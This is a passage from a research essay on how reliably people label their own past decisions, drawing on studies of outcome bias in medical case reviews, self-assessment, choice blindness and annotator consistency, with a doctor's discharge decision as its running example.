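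This reasoning assumes that the doctor knows what careful practice looks like and how risky the patients are. She can learn about both from results, though not much from a single case. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where each draw gives some information about the next. If she estimates a 2% risk of a cardiac event for each of 100 patients and 10 of them have one, her estimates are almost certainly too low, and she has been giving patients the wrong figure. Whether she was careless still depends on whether she could have known her estimates were too low.

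The calculation also concerns care, and a heart attack is even weaker evidence about whether the doctor respected an informed wish. A patient who understood his risk might have come back sooner when the pain returned, so a bad result could suggest that he had not understood. But if the doctor remembers him explaining the risk back to her, the result is almost no evidence that he misunderstood it.

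### Moral luck

The discussion so far has treated a result only as evidence of how good the decision was. Some philosophers hold that the result itself can also affect how much blame a person deserves. They call this moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in the 1970s. For example, two drivers are equally careless, but one kills a child who runs into the road and the other gets home without meeting anyone. Many people blame the first driver more, and the law usually punishes him more, though the only difference between the two was outside their control.

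Defenders of moral luck argue that people are responsible for what they actually do, and that killing a child is a different act from driving carelessly down an empty street. Williams also described agent-regret, which a truck driver feels when he kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than a bystander does, and we would think less of him if he didn't. A doctor who heard about the heart attack and said only that 2% risks happen 2% of the time might seem to be missing something, even though she would be right about the decision.

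The usual reply is that people deserve blame only for what was in their control. The two drivers took the same risk with the same indifference, so they are equally at fault. Michael Zimmerman argues that the unlucky driver is to blame for more things, a death as well as his driving, but is no more blameworthy. On this view, he may owe the family an apology or compensation that the other driver does not owe anyone, without being a worse person. Punishing him more can also make practical sense. Baron and Hershey note that courts seldom know what a person knew, and that the severity of the harm is one clue to how negligent he was. That justifies a general rule of punishing people more when the harm is worse, but the harm doesn't make a particular decision any worse.

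When participants in Kneer and Machery (2019) compared a lucky and an unlucky person who had acted the same way, the great majority found them equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong, though the outcome had more effect on the punishment they chose. When each participant saw only one of the two, the outcome affected all of these judgments, largely because a harmful outcome made the harm seem more probable in advance. Much of what looks like a belief in moral luck may therefore be hindsight bias. A doctor labeling a single discharge likewise sees only one case.

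People can label value alignment without settling this dispute. The doctor's value is about informed wishes, not what happens afterward. Someone who believes in moral luck may blame her more because of the heart attack, but should still give the discharge the same label. If she had instead written "I keep my patients from harm," that could mean that she tries to prevent harm or that she succeeds. On the second reading, counting the heart attack is not a bias. A developer who leaves the wording open will collect labels based on both readings and have no way to tell them apart.

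Agent-regret could affect even a well-worded label. A doctor who feels terrible about the heart attack may be reluctant to write that the discharge matched her values, because doing so might sound as if she has no regrets. On a yes-or-no form, "no" may be her only way to express regret, even if she would make the same decision again.

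## Evidence from medical case reviews

If the man had died of his heart attack, the doctor's department might have discussed the discharge at a morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting where clinicians review cases that ended badly. Surgeons and anesthesiologists began holding these meetings in the early twentieth century, and most specialties now have them. *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* notes that the accreditor of American medical training programs has required them since 1983.

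### What the conference decides

Morbidity and mortality conferences have no standard format, but *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) describes common practice. A department meets between once a week and once a month, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. A presenter, often a resident (a doctor in specialist training), describes the case, and a moderator leads the discussion. The doctors who treated the patient may present the case or join in from the audience. The group tries to decide what went wrong, whether the fault lay with a person or with the way the hospital works, and what should change.

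Emergency medicine training programs differ in the main aim of their case reviews. Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues (2015), in *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies*, surveyed 151 American programs. For 35% of them, the main aim was to discuss bad outcomes; for 31%, it was to find system errors; and for 17%, it was to find errors in thinking.

Medical case reviews are a useful comparison for self-labels because they examine real decisions. Reviewers have a record made at the time, know the outcome, and can judge the decision against a professional standard of care. Unlike the participants in Carlson and colleagues' memory experiments, a doctor who misremembers what she did can check the chart. But reviewers could conclude that a discharge met the standard of care without asking whether the patient understood his risk.

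De Vos and colleagues point out that doctors who present a case they were involved in know more about it but may feel shame and guilt. Other team members may hold back criticism to avoid offending them. The presenting doctor might therefore be too hard on herself while her colleagues are too easy on her, which is the reverse of the usual worry about self-labels.

Departments mostly review cases because they ended badly, so their records can't show how reviewers would have judged the same care after a good result. Researchers have had to test this with written cases. Most of these studies examine how doctors judge other people's cases, and doctors did not judge their own in any of the experiments below.

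### Changing only the ending

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient was injured. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

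Changing the injury in a case description from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs. The relative changes are larger than these figures. For example, if 70% of reviewers would approve of the care after a temporary injury, a 31-point drop would leave 39%, a little over half the original share.

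A panel could make this worse. If three reviewers vote independently at those rates, the chance that a majority approves falls from 78% to 34%. Voting reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it amplifies a bias that all the reviewers share.

Even the better outcome in these cases was an injury, so Caplan and colleagues could not show how a good outcome affects judgments of care. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) compared good outcomes with bad ones in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, giving 62 supervisors of general practice residents in the Netherlands six fictitious cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. In one case, a resident treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because of a clot. Each supervisor read three cases with good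 outcomes and three with bad ones, and scored the resident in each from 1 to 10.

The average score was 6.26 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one. The lowest passing grade in the Netherlands is 6, so a bad ending changed the average score from a pass to a fail. The resident had overlooked the other diagnosis in both versions, so supervisors may have been too lenient after good endings rather than too harsh after bad ones. We can't tell which from this experiment because it had no group that read no ending.

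The supervisors also wrote feedback, and about 97% of their points concerned the resident's reasoning rather than the result. Someone reading this feedback would have little reason to suspect outcome bias, even though the supervisors made more negative points when the patient did badly. They scored the residents again after writing the feedback, and the scores did not change. A developer who asks people to explain their labels may therefore get explanations that seem independent of the result even when the result influenced the labels.

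### Adding a group that never learns the result

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, included the missing comparison. They sent four cases to Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians, and 191 took part. The cases came from an earlier American study and ranged from excellent care to poor care. For each case, they randomly assigned doctors to read a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The doctors then said whether the care was adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

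In the headache case, where the care was excellent, the ending made no significant difference to either answer. The table shows the other three.

| Case and intended quality of care | Called adequate: bad ending | No ending | Good ending | Estimated risk: bad ending | No ending | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% | 32% | 15% | 20% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 32% |
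| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% | 62% | 49% | 38% |

In the abdominal pain case, where baseline approval of the care was 84%, a bad outcome lowered approval by 40 points and a good outcome raised it by only four. In the chest pain case, where baseline approval was 8%, a bad outcome lowered it by three points and a good outcome raised it by 16. Some of this is unavoidable, because approval had little room to rise in the first case or fall in the second. Still, the pattern suggests that outcomes mainly affect approval when they conflict with how the care would otherwise be judged.

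Reviewers who know that a case ended well will pass some poor decisions they would otherwise have failed, which matters more in a department where nearly every discharge ends well. The number of such decisions is uncertain. For the chest pain case, the 95% confidence intervals were 4% to 18% with no ending and 15% to 37% with a good one, so they overlap slightly.

The doctors' estimates of the risk also changed, so hindsight bias may have caused part of the shift in their verdicts. The design can't separate hindsight bias from outcome bias, since nobody told the doctors what the risk had been. Years of experience made no difference to how doctors rated the care.

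Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors in the headache case recognized the bad result as rare whichever ending they read, and their estimates stayed between 7% and 8%. Our doctor's careful discharge at a recorded risk of 2% has the same features, so its label may be less vulnerable to bias than most. But this is only one case, and the doctors who read it had no reason to feel guilty about it.

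### What reviewers notice once they know

Reviewers who learn an outcome may read the same record differently. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, held focus groups in which British doctors discussed how to manage a patient who might be a danger to himself or others. Halfway through, the doctors learned either that he had killed himself, that he had killed someone else or that he had come to no harm. Those who heard about a homicide began to pick out passages about risk to others that they had given less attention before. Those who heard that nothing had happened saw the original plan far more favorably.

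The doctors did not change their own choice of plan, but they became less sure of it when the outcome surprised them. This preliminary result from ten participants suggests that a person could keep the same view of what should have been done and still change her account of why, much as Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts had mattered in the Gurkha war.

Knowing that a result was bad can also make errors seem obvious that nobody would otherwise have spotted. In a study by Ballo and colleagues, which DuCoin (2025) summarizes, specialist surgeons watched videos of 25 stomach-reduction operations, 13 of which had led to complications, and tried to predict which ones had. They were right 47.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. Complications can have causes that a video doesn't show, so this doesn't prove that the operations were performed equally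 well. But a reviewer who knows that a patient bled afterward may think they see the cause clearly in the recording when it isn't visible there.

### Responsibility without avoidability

Hospitals also investigate individual incidents and recommend changes. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the severity of harm to the patient affects these judgments. The researchers recruited 212 people through social media: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 people with expertise in patient safety. Each participant read about three incidents, including a fall and a wrong dose, along with investigation findings. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which outcome.

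| Average rating (1–5) | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

Participants rated staff as more responsible when the harm was worse, but did not rate the incident as more avoidable. If hindsight had made worse outcomes look more preventable, both ratings should have risen. The harm itself therefore seems to have raised the responsibility ratings, although avoidability ratings were already so high that they had limited room to rise. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight may explain why avoidability ratings were high throughout, since participants always knew that something had gone wrong.

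Responsibility ratings changed by only about a quarter of a point, a much smaller effect than those on doctors' verdicts in the other experiments. This may be because every participant read an investigation's findings on what had contributed to the incident, so they had less to infer from the outcome.

Lea and colleagues conclude that outcomes affected safety experts less than they affected other people, but their figures more clearly support the claim that experts held staff less responsible in general. Experts with a clinical background rated staff responsibility at 2.82 on average, compared with 3.39 among healthcare staff and 3.67 among the public. A death affected experts' recommendations for punishment about as much as anyone else's. The share of experts who chose at least one punitive recommendation rose from 15% after little or no harm to 24% after a death, while the public's share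 rose from 25% to 34%. With only 41 experts, their increase amounts to four people. Training may make reviewers more lenient without making them less sensitive to the outcome.

The importance ratings suggest a bias in which actions get labeled. If people want to investigate mainly when the harm is severe, careless decisions that ended well will seldom be reviewed. A dataset built from a hospital's investigations would then have far more labels for unlucky decisions than for lucky ones.

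### How far reviewers agree

Outside labels are useful for checking self-labels only if outsiders can agree with each other. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians read the same 319 reports of patients who did poorly after leaving the hospital. The physicians judged whether medical care had caused the problem, which would make it an adverse event. This question doesn't address whether the care was good, but reviewers usually have to answer it before they can assign fault.

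One of the 30 physicians blamed medical care in 7% of the cases, and another blamed it in 68%. All 30 agreed that care was not to blame in seven cases, but they never all agreed that it was. Experience with reviews and years since medical school did not explain the differences.

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement with the rate that chance would produce:

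κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The median for pairs of physicians in this study was 0.26. If two reviewers each blamed medical care in 40% of cases, the overall rate, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.26 would mean they agreed about 64% of the time. They would disagree on more than a third of cases, even though neither of them treated the patient. A doctor's disagreement with one outside reviewer about her own case is therefore weak evidence of bias.

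Combining reviewers' judgments helps with this kind of disagreement. Forster and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often each reviewer was right without knowing the true answers. In the model, medical care had caused the problem (an adverse event) in about 46% of cases. An average reviewer caught 64% of these and wrongly blamed care in 17% of the others. Each vote for an adverse event therefore multiplies the odds by 0.64/0.17, or about 3.8. The probability of an adverse event is 77% after one such vote, 92% after two and 98% after three.

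This calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. The model estimates the truth from patterns of agreement, so a mistake that all the reviewers share will look like the right answer. All 30 physicians knew that the patient had done badly. If this made them all more likely to blame the care, the model could not have detected this bias, and adding reviewers would only have made the researchers more confident in the error.

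Reviewers agree more on whether an adverse event occurred than on whether it could have been prevented. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had reviewers reassess the records of 50 patients who had died. Kappa between the two assessments was 0.64 for whether an adverse event had occurred, but 0.32 for whether it was potentially preventable. When the same reviewer assessed a record twice, kappa for preventability was 0.64. Individual reviewers seem to have judged preventability by fairly stable standards that differed from one reviewer to another.

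When reviewers all agree, they usually agree that nobody was at fault. In *Incidence of Avoidable 30-Day Readmissions Following Hospitalization for Community-Acquired Pneumonia in France*, four reviewers judged each of 108 unplanned returns to the hospital. They were unanimous on 51, and judged only one of those avoidable. Avoidable returns were probably rare, which makes unanimous blame rare too, but a researcher who kept only the unanimous labels would still have almost no examples of poor care.

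Discussion doesn't necessarily lead people to agree. *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (2009) reports on 22 cases at a real conference, where an average of 49 surgeons and trainees voted anonymously on each case. On average, half of them saw some problem with the quality of care. That percentage varied across cases with a standard deviation of 23 points. If every vote had been unanimous, the standard deviation would have been about 50 points, so voters must have disagreed on many of the cases.

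On average, 37% of voters saw an issue with a physician's care. Of those judgments, 72% still rated the care appropriate, 2% rated it inappropriate, and the rest rated it controversial. Senior surgeons were more likely than residents to choose the harsher ratings, so a panel of senior surgeons and a panel of residents might give our doctor different outside labels for the same discharge.

### Doctors rating their own work

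Most research on doctors' self-assessment is about their general competence rather than particular decisions. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' opinions of their own competence with outside measures. Doctors misjudged themselves in two-thirds of the 17 studies, Davis told HealthDay. But a doctor who misjudges her general ability can still be right about whether she should have discharged a particular patient.

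Ratings of single operations are closer to self-labels. Kendrick, Clark and colleagues (2021) compared how residents and their teachers at 14 institutions rated the residents' performance of the same procedures. The two ratings differed in 46% of 7,382 evaluations and had a correlation of 0.47. The teachers were not rating themselves, but they had a stake in the operation, so they were not quite independent judges.

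In *Remote assessment via video evaluation (RAVVE)* by Ho, Yao et al. (2019), five rheumatologists each recorded four patient visits. Their colleagues watched the videos and rated the visits on qualities such as communication and compassion. The doctors later watched and rated their own visits. On a five-point scale, self-ratings averaged 4.70 and colleagues' ratings averaged 4.43.

The recordings largely removed the problem of misremembering, so the gap suggests that people can be lenient with themselves even when they have an accurate record. But the doctors had their colleagues' feedback available when they reviewed their own videos, and this may have lowered their self-ratings or made them defensive. The difference was also barely significant, and the analysis treated 59 ratings as independent though they came from just five doctors, so one or two generous self-raters could have produced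 the whole gap.

Some studies suggest that the weakest performers overrate themselves the most. Lipsett, Harris and Downing (2011) compared 62 surgical residents' self-ratings with ratings from colleagues, nurses and senior doctors. Residents in the lowest-performing quarter overrated themselves, and those in the top quarter underrated themselves. Random error alone can produce this pattern, because people whose colleagues happen to underrate them can land in the lowest group and look overconfident. The researchers adjusted for measurement error, which should reduce this problem.

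Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020) had a similar difficulty in *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings*. They asked 25 surgeons to rate a video of their own stomach-reduction surgery, and divided each self-rating by the rating from peers. The six surgeons with the highest ratios had lower peer scores than the six with the lowest (2.98 against 3.79 out of 5). But a lower peer score raises the ratio even when the self-rating stays the same. For example, two surgeons who both rate themselves 4 have ratios of 1.6 and 1 if their peers rate them 2.5 and 4.

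The surgeons with high ratios also had more than twice the rate of leaks after gastric bypass, a more complex operation. That difference can't be an artifact of the peer ratings. These surgeons did not have more complications after the operation they had rated. Poor skill could explain the leaks whether or not the surgeons knew about it, so this is weak evidence that overrating oneself does harm.

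Patients provide another outside view. Pakbaz, Mogren and Löfgren (2009), in *Outcomes of vaginal hysterectomy for uterovaginal prolapse*, compared surgeons' and patients' accounts of recovery after 791 operations in Sweden. Surgeon and patient agreed on whether there had been no complication, a minor one or a severe one in 73% of cases. The patient reported the worse outcome in 15.7% and the surgeon in 1.7%. In the remaining cases, one or both did not answer.

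The surgeons and patients may have meant different things by "complication", so the lopsided split may not reflect leniency. In most of the disagreements, the patient reported a minor complication and the surgeon reported none. Two-thirds of those patients had not sought further care. Surgeons sometimes gave the worse account because they knew how dangerous an event had been, as with internal bleeding that a patient rated as mild. The question was also about how the recovery had gone, not whether the surgeon had done anything wrong.

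### Two accounts of the same death

The Australian and New Zealand Audit of Surgical Mortality comes closest to comparing self-labels with outside labels. When a patient dies under a surgeon's care, the surgeon fills in a standard form about the case. *Surgical interhospital transfer mortality* describes how the audit then removes identifying details and sends the form to a surgeon in the same specialty at another hospital. If this assessor finds the information inadequate or thinks some aspect of care needs a closer look, another independent surgeon does a second, more detailed assessment.

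Raju, Guy and colleagues (2014), in *Australian and New Zealand Audit of Surgical Mortality*, analyzed 685 deaths from 2009 and 2010 that had gone through all three stages.

| | Treating surgeon | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant clinical events reported | 338 | 1,009 | 985 |
| Cases where care before surgery could have been better | 19% | 45% | 36% |

Treating surgeons also considered a delay in surgery or diagnosis significant in 6.6% of cases, compared with 20% for assessors. The assessors sometimes disagreed with each other, but much less than they disagreed with the surgeons, so ordinary disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

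The first assessor worked from the treating surgeon's form, so surgeons had often reported the facts that led the assessor to conclude something had gone wrong, without concluding so themselves. *Validation of data submitted by the treating surgeon* (2019) checked forms from the audit's Victorian branch and found 82.9% agreement on the data between surgeons and an external validator. The surgeons seem to differ from outsiders more in how they judge the facts than in what they report.

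Treating surgeons and assessors both attributed 29% to 30% of the events to factors outside the surgeon's control, so the surgeons did not obviously make excuses. If they were lenient, it was in how few events they listed.

However, the sample exaggerates the gap. These 685 deaths were about a tenth of the 6,507 that the audit reviewed, and many were included because an assessor had doubts about the care. If surgeons and assessors agreed completely about all the other deaths, the 26-point gap on care before surgery would shrink to less than three points across the whole audit. The true gap is probably between these two figures.

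The assessors also knew that every patient had died, and the experiments with altered endings suggest that this would have made them harsher. The treating surgeons knew it too, but a death can lead people to defend themselves as easily as to blame themselves. Some surgeons may have seen the problems and left them off the form. The audit is confidential, but surgeons must take part to keep their certification, so they may have had reason to be careful about what they admitted.

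A survey about hospital readmissions comes closer to our doctor's decision. In *Physician Perspectives on Factors Contributing to Readmissions and Potential Prevention Strategies*, researchers questioned the discharging doctor, the readmitting doctor and the patient's primary care doctor about 993 readmissions. Hospital doctors and primary care doctors most often pointed to the patient's understanding and ability to look after himself. In *Physician Perspectives on Readmission*, a reply to a critic of their study, Herzig and Auerbach (2017) accepted that a bias toward blaming others had almost certainly influenced the answers, though they could not say how much.

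Primary care doctors usually have no part in the decision to discharge, so doctors can't be giving this explanation only to protect their own decisions. The explanation may often be true, but it could not excuse our doctor, because her value required the man to understand his risk before he left.

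## Evidence from annotation studies

Annotators label text, images or other data, often so that developers can train AI systems on the labels. Choosing between two paragraphs matters far less to an annotator than discharging a patient matters to a doctor. But a computer records each choice exactly, so researchers can compare the choices with what the annotator later believes about them.

### Defending a choice one did not make

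Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) first demonstrated choice blindness with a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. For three of those pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead.

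Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who reported a suspicion afterward raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants with unlimited viewing time noticed more, but they caught at most 27% at the time, even when the two faces were dissimilar.

When people were handed a photograph they hadn't chosen in place of the one they had, the reasons they gave for their choice were about as long, detailed and confident as their reasons for a real choice. Some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

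Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues such as government surveillance of email. The researchers then asked participants to read three statements aloud and explain their ratings, but a hidden slip of paper had replaced two of the three with their opposites. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should.

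Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues. 69% of participants let at least one reversal stand, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The detection rates may be slightly too high because they include people who first said they had been suspicious after the researchers explained the trick, and hindsight bias could have produced some of those claims.

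People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice that it had changed, but still missed 31% of the reversals on statements they had rated 1 or 9. Those who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than others. Politically active participants noticed reversed issues more often than reversed principles, which suggests involvement in a question helps. However, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no such benefit among younger people.

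Hall and colleagues' experiment raises doubt about whether people label their past actions against the values they originally stated. Suppose the hospital's file misquotes our doctor's value as respecting "patients' wishes," omitting the word "informed." If people can defend the opposite of what they wrote minutes ago, she may well accept this slight misquotation of what she said years ago and use it to label the discharge.

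### Swapped AI responses

In Wu's annotation experiment, 50 online workers each judged 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of these judgments, the next page presented the response the worker had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 workers, 39 never objected.

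Language models then sorted the justifications by which of the two responses they fit, and Wu checked the results by hand.

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either one | 71 | 35.5% |

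In one case, the prompt asked why people call Lucifer the morning star. The worker picked a response that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker praised this response as accurate, citing the claim about brightness.

Only the 42 justifications that fit the substitute clearly show people defending a choice they hadn't made. In the 69 cases where the reasons fit the original choice, workers may have written from memory and barely looked at the page, which would be inattention rather than a false belief about what they had chosen. Wu also counted objections strictly, so a worker who criticized the response on the page without mentioning a mix-up counted as not having noticed.

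Nine workers who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. Another 11 had objected at least once, so 20 of the 50 workers showed some awareness. The 11 objected to only 18 of their 44 swaps.

The workers had little reason to speak up. The page presented the response as theirs, and they would have gained nothing by correcting it. The study admitted only workers whose past clients had approved at least 95% of their work, and such workers may prefer not to contradict a client's website. Many may also have had no strong preference, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

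The small sample is a lesser problem, since even the bottom of the confidence interval is 86%, though the four swaps per person are not fully independent. A bigger problem, which Wu acknowledges, is that ordinary annotation often keeps both responses on the screen and doesn't ask for reasons. People also caught reversed moral opinions about five times as often as Wu's workers objected to swapped responses. If a chart wrongly stated that the doctor had admitted the man, she would probably notice more often than the workers did. She might still miss a smaller error, such as a note that he had repeated the risk back to her.

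The experiment casts doubt on the reasons people give afterward. It doesn't show that the workers' first choices were wrong, because Wu changed the record after each choice and did not test the choice itself. Suppose an auditor checks a log of past choices by asking people to justify the entries. If they always give an ordinary reason for a correct entry, and do so for 91% of incorrect ones, such a reason multiplies the odds that the entry is correct by 1/0.91, or about 1.1. An entry that was 90% likely to be correct is then 91% likely.

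The auditor could learn more by comparing each reason with both options. Of the 182 justifications given without an objection, 69 (38%) fit the response the worker had originally picked, so the comparison would have revealed the swap in those cases. The next section covers Wu's work on how incorrect labels affect reward models.

### Labeling the same item twice

Researchers can also test an annotator's judgments by having her label the same item again later, which requires no deception. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) combined this kind of repeat test with deception. Forty people chose between the same pairs of faces twice in one session. They picked the same face 93% of the time if their first choice had been left alone, but only 57% of the time if the experimenter had swapped it for the other face. An error in the record of someone's choices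 may therefore affect what she chooses next, as well as what she says about the past.

People are less consistent when the delay is longer and the items are harder. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 online annotators to label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks included judging whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive or negative. The annotators gave the same label both times in 74% of cases. That is probably lower than for typical texts, because the researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

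On the offensive-language task, which had only two possible labels, annotators agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3% of the time. Suppose an annotator gives her usual answer to a text most of the time but departs from it with probability p. Her two labels match if she gives her usual answer both times or departs from it both times, which has a probability of

(1 − p)² + p²

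A person who departs from their usual answer about 15% of the time would label a text the same way twice 74.4% of the time. Two people with the same usual answers and the same inconsistency would also disagree on 25.6% of the texts. People actually disagreed on 31.7%, so most of the disagreement could have come from individual inconsistency rather than differences of opinion. If doctors' labels are this unstable, a doctor and a colleague could disagree on about a quarter of her discharges even if neither was biased.

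Moral judgments can be similarly unstable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependents, years on the waiting list and how much they drank. Participants answered 60 questions in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time to make them harder to recognize.

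On average, participants gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were less consistent when the features favored different answers. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. If the people who dropped out were less careful, the true rates are higher.

Some participants seemed to simplify their rule over time and consider fewer features, while others changed their answers with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should respond differently to a person who has thought further and one who is tired, but developers can't tell which is which from the choices alone. Similarly, if a doctor labels her decision to discharge a patient a match with her value in March and labels the same decision a violation in June, she may have come to understand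 what that value requires, or she may have been tired after a long shift.

Clear rules make annotators far more consistent. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a scholar labeled the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The scholar labeled repeated phrases weeks or months apart, without a record of the earlier decisions, and the labels matched more than 99% of the time. The paper notes that consistency is easiest with repeated phrases.

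| Task | People | Time between labels | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar of repeated Latin phrases | 1 | Weeks or months | Over 99% same label |
| More attractive face, no swap | 40 | Same session | 93% same choice |
| Which patient should get a kidney | 404 | Up to two weeks | 80% to 94% matched the person's usual answer |
| Four language tasks, disputed texts | 16 | Two weeks | 74% same label |

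The third figure measures something slightly different from the others, because two answers can differ even if only one of them departs from the usual answer.

Shvets (2026) reports in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled what each segment did in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places, but the labels changed in every myth. Our doctor could likewise describe the evening of the discharge in the same way twice and still change her mind about whether to call what she did respect for the patient's wishes.

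A small average change in scale ratings can hide larger changes in individual ratings. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated pairs of AI responses on five-point scales and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings moved by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The average would be 0.25 if a quarter of the ratings moved by a full point and the rest stayed the same. On a scale where 3 means "partly matched my value" and 4 means "mostly matched," a one-point change could matter.

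Developers seldom know how consistent their annotators are. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on natural language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves when labeling the same item again. They propose using this measure alongside agreement between annotators to interpret labels. If annotators are each consistent but disagree with each other, the labels probably reflect different but equally valid perspectives. Their experiment did not support this way of interpreting labels, since two researchers' opinions about which texts were subjective or ambiguous did not explain the agreement rates.

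For self-labels, the scheme would also mistake a doctor's consistent leniency toward herself for a valid perspective.

### When authors label their own writing

Annotation researchers sometimes treat a person's label of their own work as the correct answer. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit posts they had written in the past year and mark the emotions in each. Participants labeled 729 posts and could choose any of 27 emotions or "neutral."

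Six other people then labeled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models also labeled the posts. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels. The table shows the averages across emotions. The F1 score combines the first two columns and is 1 when the outsiders match the author perfectly.

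| Who labeled the post | Share of the author's labels they found | Share of their labels that the author had also chosen | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |

On at least half of the posts, the majority vote of annotators who differed from the author matched none of the author's labels. Voting may have understated how well the human annotators did, because when three people each see a different emotion, none gets a majority. The language models found more of the author's emotions, but their labels were no more likely to be right than those of people similar to the author. The models were from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones might do better.

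Outsiders were good at identifying authors' emotions when the posts stated them directly, with words such as "happy" or "thank you," but did badly when the text gave few clues. One author introduced a pet dove in a few cheerful words and labeled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Posts from Reddit discussions were difficult to label without the rest of the conversation. Some authors also chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional, so outsiders who relied on the wording could mislabel them.

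Li and colleagues used the labels given by the people who wrote the posts as the reference standard, because the question was what the writers felt and only they had direct access to that. The standard is imperfect. Some labels looked careless, but the researchers kept them because they had no outside way to verify them. The writers were also labeling posts up to a year old, so some may have been inferring how they had felt instead of remembering it.

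The author's own label is less safe to use as the standard when it judges whether an act was good. A doctor who reports that she respected her patient's wishes is also judging herself, whereas someone who reports that she felt love for her dove has little to gain by getting it wrong. Records and other people's accounts can also confirm or contradict much of what the doctor reports about the discharge, though she remains the best source on what she meant by "informed" when she wrote down her value.

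If a developer treated a person's label of her own action as correct by definition, her error rate would be zero, and every disagreement with a panel would count as the panel's mistake. Treating the panel as correct could be just as misleading, because a chart can leave out as much as a post does.

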